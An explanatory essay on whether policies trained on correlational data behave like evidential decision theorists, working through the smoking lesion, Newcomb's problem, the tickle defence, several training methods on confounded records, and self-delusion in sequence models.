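# Do policies learned from correlational data act like evidential decision theorists?

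## The smoking lesion and two ways to value an act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. Nearly every version has the agent pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by how good an outcome it would expect on learning that the act took place, while an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about. The two theories usually agree, because most acts that are correlated with good outcomes are correlated with them because they help cause them.

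The exceptions matter for machine learning because engineers often train a policy, the rule by which a program turns what it observes into an action, on records of what other people or programs did and how it turned out. In such records, an act can correlate with an outcome that it does nothing to produce. A policy that chose by those correlations would seem to be an evidential decision theorist, even if nobody meant to build one. The usual example concerns cigarettes and is older than the machine learning.

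### The story and where it came from

Susan is wondering whether to smoke. She believes that smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who tells the story this way, thinks she clearly should smoke, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees.

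In reality, smoking does cause lung cancer, but the story borrows a hypothesis that some people once took seriously. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) argued that the statistics then available allowed other explanations, including that a common cause, "the individual genotype", influenced both the habit and the disease. Fisher's *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) added some data on twins, whose smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 per cent of identical pairs and 51 per cent of fraternal pairs. This is some evidence that genes influence smoking, but it doesn't show whether the same genes cause cancer, as the hypothesis also requires.

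Tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that this assumption fails for anyone who follows EDT. To such a person, smoking is bad news whether it causes cancer or only indicates a disposition to it, so quitting is sensible either way.

Philosophers wanted the example because it looks like a plain case in which EDT gives bad advice. In 1969, Robert Nozick had already described a gene that causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a taste for academic life, and asked whether someone who might carry it should avoid graduate school. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972, used smoking and a genetic disposition to make a similar point. An act may be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich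 would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. The problem doesn't depend on smoking. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten, where petting is a sign of a parasite but not a cause of it, and argues that problems with this structure are fairly common.

### Conditioning and intervening

The causal structure of Susan's problem fits in a graph with three nodes:

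smoking ← lesion → cancer

An arrow means that one variable influences another. No arrow runs from smoking to cancer, yet the two correlate because the lesion makes both more likely. The lesion is a confounder, a variable that influences both the act and the outcome. If the records leave it out, it is a hidden confounder. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give an example from driving. Bad road or weather conditions that nobody logged may affect both whether a driver brakes and whether there is an accident. Someone reading the log could then find that braking is associated with accidents, and might conclude that braking causes them.

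We can either condition on an act in such a graph or intervene on it. Conditioning treats the act as an observed fact, which is evidence about its causes as well as its effects. If all we know about a stranger is that she smokes, we should think it more likely that she has the lesion. Intervening, written do(a), sets the act from outside and leaves beliefs about its causes unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines the variable with a constant. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking. A stranger whom an experimenter has ordered to smoke is no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion.

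The two decision theories correspond to these two operations. Writing U for utility:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | a], the utility expected on learning that the act was done.
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(a)], the utility expected from bringing the act about.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) explains the contrast in terms of a population. E[U | smoke] is the average utility among the people who smoke, while E[U | do(smoke)] is what the population's average utility would be if everybody smoked.

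### The same records, two rankings

Some numbers make the disagreement concrete. Suppose that 30 per cent of people have the lesion. With it, a person smokes with probability 0.8 and gets cancer with probability 0.9. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. In a population of 1,000 the expected counts are these:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
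| With the lesion | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Without the lesion | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |
| Cancer cases | 230 | 110 | 340 |

Of the 380 smokers, 230 get cancer, which is 60.5 per cent. Of the 620 non-smokers, 110 do, or 17.7 per cent. The evidential values follow directly:

E[U | smoke] = 10 − 100 × 0.605 ≈ −50.5

E[U | abstain] = 0 − 100 × 0.177 ≈ −17.7

So an evidential decision theorist abstains, by a margin of nearly 33 points. (Defenders of EDT reply that a person who notices her own urge to smoke has had the bad news already, an argument that goes by the name of the tickle defence.)

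For the causal values, the chance of cancer has to stay at its level in the whole population, 34 per cent, because neither smoking nor abstaining changes who has the lesion:

E[U | do(smoke)] = 10 − 100 × 0.34 = −24

E[U | do(abstain)] = 0 − 100 × 0.34 = −34

A causal decision theorist smokes, and comes out exactly 10 points ahead, which is what the smoking is worth.

It helps to see where the two calculations diverge. Split people by lesion, and smoking is better in both groups: −80 against −90 for those who have it, 0 against −10 for those who don't. Both theories average over these group values. What differs is the weights:

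E[U | a] = P(lesion | a) × E[U | a, lesion] + P(no lesion | a) × E[U | a, no lesion]

E[U | do(a)] = P(lesion) × E[U | a, lesion] + P(no lesion) × E[U | a, no lesion]

In the evidential sum, the weight on the lesion is 0.63 for smoking and just under 0.10 for abstaining. In the causal sum, it is 0.3 for both. Conditioning therefore compares a group in which most people have the lesion with one in which few do, and counts the difference against smoking. This problem arises only when the confounder is hidden. If the records included the lesion and the agent could check whether she had it, the weights would drop out and both theorists would smoke.

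The smokers in the table cannot all be EDT or CDT agents. Sjölander notes that such an agent's beliefs and decision theory fully determine its act, so if the lesion affects neither, it can influence smoking only among people who choose in some other way. The correlation holds among those people, and a policy trained on their records is not one of them. Unless the lesion somehow reaches the policy's inputs, the policy's choices carry no information about anyone's lesion. Treating its act as another row of the table therefore assumes a link between act and lesion that no longer exists.

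Sjölander proves that a population following CDT does at least as well on average as one following EDT, provided that people have correct beliefs and that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the act she takes. In the example, average utility is −34 under EDT, where everybody abstains, and −24 under CDT, where everybody smokes. The number of cancers is 340 either way. This gives some reason, beyond the intuition about Susan, to call the evidential choice an error here.

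### Newcomb's problem

The proviso about decision theories and utility fails in the puzzle that started the debate, which Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined you and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99 per cent of past cases. An evidential decision theorist takes one box, because the expected payout is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the money is already in place and two boxes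 hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the prediction was. Neal observes that, with these sums, the two theories disagree once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent.

In Newcomb's problem, as in the smoking lesion, an act correlates with something good that it does not cause. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats medical cases like the smoking lesion as realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) obtains the causal model for the smoking lesion just by renaming the variables in the model for Newcomb's problem, so to a causal decision theorist the two are the same problem.

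In Newcomb's problem, though, the correlation comes from a prediction of the agent, and a good predictor may respond to how the agent decides. Switching decision theories wouldn't change whether Susan has the lesion, but if a player switched, the predictor examining that player might well predict something else. Sjölander draws this influence as an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, which the smoking graph lacks, and shows that EDT earns more than CDT if the influence is strong enough. The difference also motivates a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An FDT agent takes one box because the prediction depends on its decision procedure, and it smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on that procedure.

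The smoking lesion is a better test than Newcomb's problem of whether a policy confuses correlation with control, because nearly everyone would count abstaining from smoking as a mistake. People still disagree after fifty-seven years about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, so a policy that takes one box has not clearly made a mistake.

### Three ways to train a policy

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning, without rewards, to train a policy to predict what a demonstrator did from what the policy observes. For example, a policy might learn to steer as a human driver would when seeing the same road. If the driver could see something that the policy cannot, the driver's reasons become a hidden confounder.

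In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset also records a numerical reward, which plays the role of utility, and the aim is to learn a policy that earns a high reward. The learner gets a fixed dataset and cannot act in the environment to check its inferences. This approach is attractive in fields such as medicine, where experimenting may be slow or dangerous. Hidden confounders do the most obvious harm in offline learning, yet *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning literature does not consider them.

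An online learner acts, observes the result and adjusts. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise says that standard models assume a learner who can intervene, and that unobserved confounders arise when the data come instead from passively observing someone else. If an online learner decided whether to smoke by tossing a coin, the lesion would not affect its choice, and the cancer rate would be 34 per cent whether or not it smoked.

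That contrast matches the one between the theories. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can apply EDT by watching similar agents face the same decision and noting what they did and what they got. Applying CDT requires the effect of an intervention, which they propose to measure with a randomised trial in which whoever assigns the acts stands outside the system, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. Plain records of other people's choices are therefore enough for an evidential decision theorist, but a causal decision theorist needs further assumptions to use them.

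### What "acting like" a decision theory means

A policy acts like an evidential decision theorist if its choices rank acts by their conditional expectations E[U | a], whatever it computes internally. This behavioural criterion is workable even if the policy is a neural network that contains nothing like a probability of cancer given smoking. Training on such records therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy *is* an evidential decision theorist, even if it acts like one.

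Decision theorists have long reasoned in this "as if" way. Their representation theorems show that when an agent's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, some set of probabilities and utilities gives expected utilities that agree with those preferences, even if the agent never calculated anything. One such theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to James Joyce, yields either evidential or causal decision theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities. So preferences alone may not settle which theory an agent follows. In the smoking example, however, the table fixes both sets of probabilities in advance, so one can check which set the choices match.

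A single choice is still weak evidence, since a policy might abstain for reasons unrelated to cancer. Varying the payoffs gives stronger evidence. The gap in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers amounts to a loss of 42.8 points, so a policy that ranks acts by E[U | a] should start to smoke once smoking is worth more than that. A policy that ranks them by E[U | do(a)] should smoke as soon as smoking is worth anything at all. A policy that ignores utilities will not switch however much smoking is worth.

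Even so, behaviour on the smoking data cannot show whether an agent is an evidential decision theorist or a causal one with a mistaken model of the world. Sjölander represents an agent's decision theory and its model of the world as separate variables. An evidential decision theorist who understands the lesion perfectly and a causal decision theorist who wrongly believes that smoking causes cancer at the rates in the table both abstain, and both switch at 42.8. To distinguish them, one would have to inform them that the correlation is not causal, for instance by showing them a randomised trial, and see which one starts smoking.

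## What four training methods learn from the same smoking data

Suppose somebody records whether each of the 1,000 people in the smoking example smoked and whether they got cancer. Nobody tests for the lesion, so the dataset contains only four kinds of record. Smoking adds 10 to a person's return, which is their total reward, and cancer subtracts 100.

| Record | People | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked, no cancer | 150 | +10 |
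| Abstained, no cancer | 510 | 0 |
| Smoked, cancer | 230 | −90 |
| Abstained, cancer | 110 | −100 |

An engineer trains a policy on these records and then uses it to decide whether new people from the same population smoke. The policy's choices are independent of who has the lesion, so its average return is −34 plus 10 times the fraction of people it makes smoke.

### What each method does

A behavioural clone of the people in the survey has no inputs that distinguish one person from another, so the best it can do is match the overall rate by smoking 38 per cent of the time. It doesn't maximise anything, and changing the payoffs would make no difference. If the engineer had the clone take the most common action instead of sampling one, it would always abstain. That would look like EDT, but only because most people in the survey abstain.

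Offline reinforcement learning does use the returns. One common way is to learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Here there is one decision and nothing to observe beforehand, so there are just two values to learn. Training starts from a guess and, after each record, moves the value of the recorded action a small step α towards the return:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (return − Q(a))

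With enough records and small enough steps, each value settles at the average return among the people who took that action:

Q(smoke) = (150 × 10 − 230 × 90) / 380 ≈ −50.5

Q(abstain) = −(110 × 100) / 620 ≈ −17.7

These are E[U | smoke] and E[U | abstain]. A policy that takes the action with the higher Q-value abstains, and keeps abstaining unless smoking is worth more than 42.8, so it passes the behavioural test for acting like an evidential decision theorist. But it greatly overestimates its own return. Its Q-value for abstaining is −17.7, while it actually gets −34, which is worse than the clone gets by ignoring returns altogether. Surveying a million more people would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

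A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the action from the return that followed it. To use it, the engineer enters a high return, and the policy outputs an action that accompanied that return in the data. All 150 people with the best return, +10, smoked, so the policy always smokes when given a return of +10.

A policy conditioned on the best return smokes because nobody can get +10 without smoking. The 230 smokers who got −90 don't affect its choice. Its behavior matches CDT's here, and would still match if the payoffs were varied, because it smokes whenever smoking is worth anything. But if smoking caused cancer at the rates in the survey, the records would be the same and the policy would still smoke, whereas a causal decision theorist who knew the facts would abstain. Ignoring the bad outcomes of an action also causes trouble in games of chance, where a high return may be luck.

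A policy asked only for "no cancer" smokes about 23 per cent of the time, because 150 of the 660 people who didn't get cancer smoked. (Asked for cancer, it would smoke 68 per cent of the time.) The drop from 38 to 23 per cent brings the policy closer to EDT, since it smokes less only because smokers get cancer more often. But an evidential decision theorist who cared only about avoiding cancer would never smoke, whereas this policy smokes as often as the people without cancer did.

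The online learner can use the same update rule as the offline one, but it learns from the results of its own choices. If it decides by coin toss for each of the first few thousand people, cancer will be about equally common among smokers and abstainers. The Q-values are then −24 for smoking and −34 for abstaining, so the learner settles on smoking. This fits what psychologists call the law of effect, the tendency to repeat actions that were followed by reward.

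| Policy | How often it smokes | Average return once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 38% | −30.2 |
| Offline Q-values | never | −34 |
| Return-conditioned, asked for +10 | always | −24 |
| Return-conditioned, asked for no cancer | 23% | −31.7 |
| Online learner | always | −24 |

A coin chose the acts in the online learner's records, so conditioning and intervening agree, and computing E[U | a] from those records also gives −24 and −34. The online learner's values therefore don't show that it is a causal decision theorist. The offline learner goes wrong with the same rule because people chose the acts in its records, and the lesion influenced their choices.

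### Recording the urge

Suppose the survey had also asked people whether they felt an urge to smoke. Say that 90 per cent of people with the lesion feel one and 10 per cent of people without it do. People with the urge smoke with probability 0.875, and the others with probability 0.125. These numbers give back the old smoking rates (for people with the lesion, 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8), so the records are the same as before with one more column. In a survey of 8,000 people, the counts come out whole:

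| | People | Cancer cases | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smoked | 2,380 | 1,750 | 73.5% |
| Urge, abstained | 340 | 250 | 73.5% |
| No urge, smoked | 660 | 90 | 13.6% |
| No urge, abstained | 4,620 | 630 | 13.6% |

Smokers still get cancer more often overall, but not among people with the same urge. The offline Q-values are now −63.5 for smoking and −73.5 for abstaining when there is an urge, and −3.6 and −13.6 when there isn't, so smoking is 10 higher in both cases. The algorithm still computes conditional expectations, as EDT does, but it now agrees with CDT. Conditioning the return-conditioned policy on "no cancer" no longer has any effect. It smokes 87.5 per cent of the time with the urge and 12.5 per cent without, exactly like a clone that observes the urge.

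All this depends on the lesion influencing smoking only through the urge. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* states this condition as the independence of having the lesion and smoking, given that Susan likes to smoke.

How exactly does it have to hold? A lesion raises the chance of cancer by 0.8, and cancer costs 100, so among people with the same recorded urge

Q(smoke) − Q(abstain) = 10 − 80 × [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)]

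The offline learner therefore smokes as long as the lesion is less than 12.5 percentage points more common among the smokers in the group. Suppose people misreport their urge 10 per cent of the time, at random. Then 77 per cent of the smokers who report an urge have the lesion, against 34 per cent of the abstainers who report one, and the policy goes back to abstaining by a margin of 24 points. It also abstains for people who report no urge. Even 2 per cent misreporting is enough to make it abstain for those who report one. This is because few people with a real urge abstain, and the much larger group with no urge can outnumber them even if only a small share misreport.

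### The tickle defence

Philosophers used the urge to smoke to defend EDT long before anybody trained a policy on such data. The tickle defence is named after the noticeable "tickle" that the lesion is supposed to produce. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the defence also covers people without the urge, since noticing that one has no desire to smoke is also evidence about the lesion, and smoking anyway adds no further evidence. So EDT permits smoking whether or not a person has the urge.

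Ellery Eells developed the argument most fully, and Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT, also gave a version of it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Eells didn't need a literal sensation. Eells assumed that a common cause could make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Her knowledge of those beliefs and desires, which Eells called the metatickle, would then tell her everything about the cause that the act could. On this view, the two theories agree even on Newcomb's problem, because an evidential decision theorist who knows her own beliefs and desires takes both boxes. Some philosophers unhappy with CDT didn't want that result, and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, list Terence Horgan among those who defended taking one box.

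The argument has two weak points, both raised by David Lewis. The common cause might influence the choice by some other route, and the agent might not know her own beliefs and desires well enough. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem, but asked what a partly rational one should do if she "cannot quite tell the strengths" of her beliefs and desires. Huttegger answers that we should compare decision theories at their best, and that CDT also asks for more than people can manage, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship. That seems fair for ideal rationality. It helps an engineer less, because she has to work with the urge as the survey recorded it, and having 2 per cent of the answers wrong can be too much. Huttegger notes that Arif Ahmed, who favours EDT, has also criticised the argument's assumptions.

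Brian Skyrms found a different problem that remains even if we grant both of Eells's assumptions. Eells and Jeffrey describe an agent who has finished deliberating and knows her own mind, but they don't show that she would get there. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent facing Newcomb's problem starts out undecided and moves towards whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. At first, taking one box looks much better, so she moves that way. But as she becomes surer of what she will do, her act gives her less evidence about the prediction. With $1 million and $1,000 at stake, the two acts have equal expected utility once her choice shifts the probability of the million by only a tenth of a percentage point. She stops there, almost decided on one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In the smoking example, the same model could leave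 Susan leaning towards abstaining, stuck where the lesion is exactly 12.5 percentage points more likely if she smokes than if she abstains.

Huttegger repairs the defence by changing one assumption. In Skyrms's model, the act stops being news only when the agent is certain what she will do. In Huttegger's, its news value keeps shrinking for as long as she deliberates, even while the two acts are tied. A tie then can't last, because a little more self-knowledge makes taking both boxes the better option. She may lean towards one box for a while, but she ends up certain that she will take both. This seems right about ties, since an agent whose act is still news to her has a reason to keep deliberating.

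Huttegger accepts that the repair has limits. It works if deliberation eventually uncovers nearly everything that links the act to the state of the world. An agent who believes that hidden factors influence her choice may think the predictor knows more about her than she can learn by reflecting, and EDT may then still favour taking one box. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends the model to decisions in which leaning towards one act makes the other look better. In the title's story, a man flees from Damascus to Aleppo to avoid Death, who has predicted this and is waiting there. Khan shows that under a plausible version of the tickle, the model gives no resolute answer to such problems. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, had already argued that even ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would make different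 choices in some Newcomb problems where neither act is better in every state.

Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the question of hidden influences by building a case in which no urge could help. Captors privately toss a fair coin. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain he would decide the same way each time.

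Now he sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90 per cent. If he is someone who pays, red is weaker evidence, because this might be the second round and he might have rigged the light himself. In a version where the two lights differ in brightness, which removes a technical objection, his chance of torture if he pays is about 87 per cent. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect the coin. Knowing his own desires doesn't help, because the evidence comes from what his choice implies about his choice in the other round. Isaacs and Levinstein note that the verdict would plausibly change if EDT also required an act to look best on the assumption that one will do it, though they have other objections to such requirements. The case is good evidence that the tickle defence can't rescue EDT everywhere, but it doesn't weaken the defence of smoking,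 where the correlation does run through an urge.

### Whose correlation is it?

A more direct way to defend EDT is to question whether the survey's statistics apply to the agent at all. Huw Price made this argument using a chocolate lover called Coco, and *Egan and Agents* retells the story. A pre-migrainous state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but chocolate doesn't cause migraines. Suppose a migraine is worth −100 and chocolate +1, and the chance of being in this state is 0.9 for people who eat chocolate and 0.2 for people who don't. Then eating has an evidential value of −89 and abstaining has −20, so Coco should apparently abstain.

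But most people who abstain do so because they don't want chocolate. Coco would abstain only to avoid the bad news, and that motive explains his abstaining without reference to his physical state. He belongs to a subclass of abstainers that the general statistics don't describe, and he should use all his evidence, including evidence about his motives. Price thinks Coco can't estimate how common the state is in that subclass, so Coco should leave it out of the calculation and eat the chocolate.

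The argument is stronger for a policy trained on the smoking records than for Coco, because here we can work out the missing probability. A reference class is the set of cases whose statistics we apply to a new case. The offline learner uses the people in the survey, whose lesions influenced what they did, but it should use the people for whom the policy decides. If the lesion doesn't influence the policy, 30 per cent of those people have it whichever act the policy takes. With 0.3 as the probability of the lesion, EDT's formula gives the same values as CDT.

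An evidential decision theorist with a correct model of herself would therefore smoke, even if nobody had recorded the urge. The offline learner behaves like an evidential decision theorist who believes she is a random member of the survey. It does apply the evidential formula, but calling its mistake "the evidential one" is somewhat misleading, because EDT doesn't require agents to condition on other people's acts as if they were their own.

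A causal decision theorist may object that "the lesion doesn't influence the policy" is a causal claim, and EDT was supposed to do without causal knowledge. But EDT needs only the weaker claim that the policy's acts and the lesion will be uncorrelated once the policy is in use. The survey can't establish that, because it contains no acts by the policy. The engineer knows it from what the program takes as input, or finds it out by running the program, as the online learner does. So under either theory, an agent seems to need something beyond the survey to get the right answer.

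*Egan and Agents* raises a problem for Price's argument. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he shouldn't, and EDT ordinarily agrees. But if Paul would refrain only to avoid learning that he is a psychopath, he too belongs to an unknown subclass, and by Price's reasoning he should ignore the link between pressing and psychopathy. *Egan and Agents* instead recommends keeping the statistics and having the agent pretend that the troublesome state is equally likely whichever act he chooses. Averaging Coco's two probabilities to 0.55 gives eating chocolate a value of −54 and abstaining −55. Any other common probability would also leave chocolate ahead by 1. Paul still doesn't press, because pressing would kill him if he is a psychopath. A designer could adopt this rule, but applying it requires knowing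 which features the act doesn't affect, and the survey doesn't contain that information either.

### When the lesion does reach the policy

The reference-class argument assumes that the lesion doesn't influence the policy's choices, which is sometimes false. In the online learner's coin example, suppose that half the people ignore the coin and do what they would have done anyway, and that the log records only who smoked. In that log, 44 per cent of the smokers have the lesion, against 19 per cent of the abstainers, and the learner abstains by a margin of about 10 points. Even about a quarter of the people ignoring the coin is enough to make the learner abstain. These records come from the setting in which the policy acts, and the correlation in them is real, but abstaining still doesn't prevent cancer.

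An easy remedy is to log the coin's result alongside what the person did. The coin is independent of the lesion, so a learner that compares people by the action the coin assigned them will find smoking better. Recording the person's inclination also works, which is why some algorithms for bandits, the simplest online learning problems, take the agent's intention as an input.

The problem is harder when the hidden factor influences the decision itself and the agent cannot observe it. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes such a case with robots. Half of them love smoking and value it at +10. The others value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The part of a robot that calculates expected utilities uses its real preferences, but the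 part that holds its beliefs has no information about those preferences and cannot observe the calculation, so the tickle defence doesn't work.

If all the robots follow EDT and each also smokes at random on rare occasions, there are always some smokers to learn from. If both types smoked equally rarely, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, and the smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be nearly certain evidence of destruction, and they would stop. Their smoking rate settles where the added expected loss from destruction, given that a robot smokes, equals the +10 from smoking. At that rate, 60 per cent of smoking robots are smoke-lovers, compared with almost exactly 50 per cent of abstaining robots. If the others smoke 1 per cent of the time by accident, the smoke-lovers smoke only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Smoke-lovers who followed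 CDT would smoke, whereas these give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking and the hunter destroys them anyway.

Every robot in this reference class runs EDT on the same design, so the reference class is correct, but EDT still makes the lesion-type mistake. This is the strongest argument against the claim that EDT goes wrong only when it is given the wrong statistics. The argument's weakness is that the robots' design is strange. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls it "simply a bad agent design", though not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems, and leaves open whether other kinds of self-ignorance would lead to the same result.

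One commenter on the piece gives a version of the example in which CDT goes wrong. A smoke-lover gets +10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not, robots of the other type always lose by smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it is equally likely to be either type, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so the hunter is certain to destroy it if it smokes. It therefore smokes and gets +10. The commenter blames both this failure and the one in the original example on the robots' design, because each robot calculates with its real preferences while being unsure what they are. Another commenter defends CDT, arguing that a robot with even odds of being either type is right to abstain. This commenter thinks smoking seems better only because we imagine the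 robot noticing a warm feeling when it thinks about smoking, which would be a tickle.

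## Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

The policies trained on the smoking records made one choice per person and kept no memory of it. Many systems act repeatedly and base each action on everything that has happened so far, including their own earlier actions. A sequence model can do this, since it learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. An engineer can train one on recordings of an expert at work, then use it as a policy by carrying out whatever action it predicts the expert would take next.

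Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain how the memory can mislead such a policy. An expert's past actions are good evidence about what the expert knew, but the model treats the policy's own past actions as the same kind of evidence, even though the policy never had that knowledge. The paper calls this self-delusion. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun first described the problem in 2010.

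### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize, worth +1, and the other holds a frog, worth −1, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let θ be the box with the prize, *a* the box opened and *o* what is inside it. Recordings of the expert include *a* and *o* but not θ, so θ is a hidden confounder. Unlike in the smoking lesion, the act affects the outcome, since opening the wrong box gets you a frog.

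A model trained on the recordings first has to predict which box the expert opens. The expert opens each one half the time, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2, and a policy that samples from this prediction picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. The model now predicts the contents by working out where the prize must be:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1

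The same happens with box 2, so whichever box the policy picks, the model predicts the prize with certainty, but half the time the box contains a frog.

The calculation would be correct if the expert had opened the box. The 1 and the 0 in the first line are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 or box 2. But the policy picked this box without knowing θ, so its choice says nothing about where the prize is. Intervening on the action leaves P(θ) at 1/2:

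P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

As with the lesion, the two answers would agree if the policy could see θ.

To use the second formula, one has to know whether θ affects the action or the action affects θ. If the prize instead appeared in whichever box the player opened, the recordings would look exactly the same, but predicting the prize with certainty would be right.

### A bandit that repeats itself

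False confidence does little harm in a game that ends after one move. Ortega and colleagues study its effect over time with a five-armed bandit problem. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given these probabilities but not told which arm is best. Each round, it computes how likely each arm is to be the best, then samples a pull from its prediction of what the expert would do.

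Suppose the policy first pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Each arm started with a probability of 0.2 of being the best. If the model conditions on the pull, it multiplies this by the chance that the expert would pull arm 3 and by the chance that the pull would then fail:

Arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03

Any other given arm is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

P(arm 3 is best) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) ≈ 0.33

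So the arm has just failed, and the model now rates it more highly than before. If the model intervenes on the pull, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

P(arm 3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

Had the pull paid, the two answers would have been 0.82 and 0.43.

Pulling an arm counts six to one in its favour against any other arm, while a failure counts only three to one against it. Under conditioning, every pull therefore makes an arm look better compared with the rest, even if the pull fails. Three failures in a row raise the probability that arm 3 is best to 0.67, when they should lower it to less than 0.01. Playing for longer doesn't reliably help. Once the model is nearly sure of a wrong arm, each further round multiplies the odds favouring that arm over the best one by about 1.7 on geometric average. Under intervention, each round would multiply them by about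 0.7.

The paper prints three sample runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Under conditioning, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run and collected five rewards, pulled arm 2 fourteen times in another, and happened to settle on arm 1 in the third. Under intervention, it tried several arms in all three runs and then pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. These runs are weak evidence, though the arithmetic shows the same tendency without them. Even a model that was certain arm 3 was best should pull it only 60 per cent of the time, so nineteen pulls out of twenty is more repetition than the stated probabilities would normally produce.

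Treating past pulls as interventions gives a policy that statisticians already knew as Thompson sampling. The policy uses its current probabilities to sample a guess about which arm is best, pulls that arm, and updates on the result. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

### Dialogue

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the language model's own words are actions. The hidden variable is what the people who wrote the training text knew or intended, which the model cannot see. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary fast-food assistant. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant says cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant still says cheeseburgers.

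People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu, so in human text the sentence is good evidence about the menu. The assistant sampled the sentence without having seen the menu, but once the sentence is in the conversation, the model conditions on it as it would on anyone else's statement.

Suppose the user supplies the first and third words of a sequence and the model supplies the second. In predicting the fourth, a model that conditions on everything uses

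P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

A model that treats its own word as an intervention leaves out the third factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁). The word still appears in the last factor, because the user's reply may depend on it. The model can therefore learn from the user's reply, but not from having written the word. The paper compares this to the brain sending a copy of each motor command to its own sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

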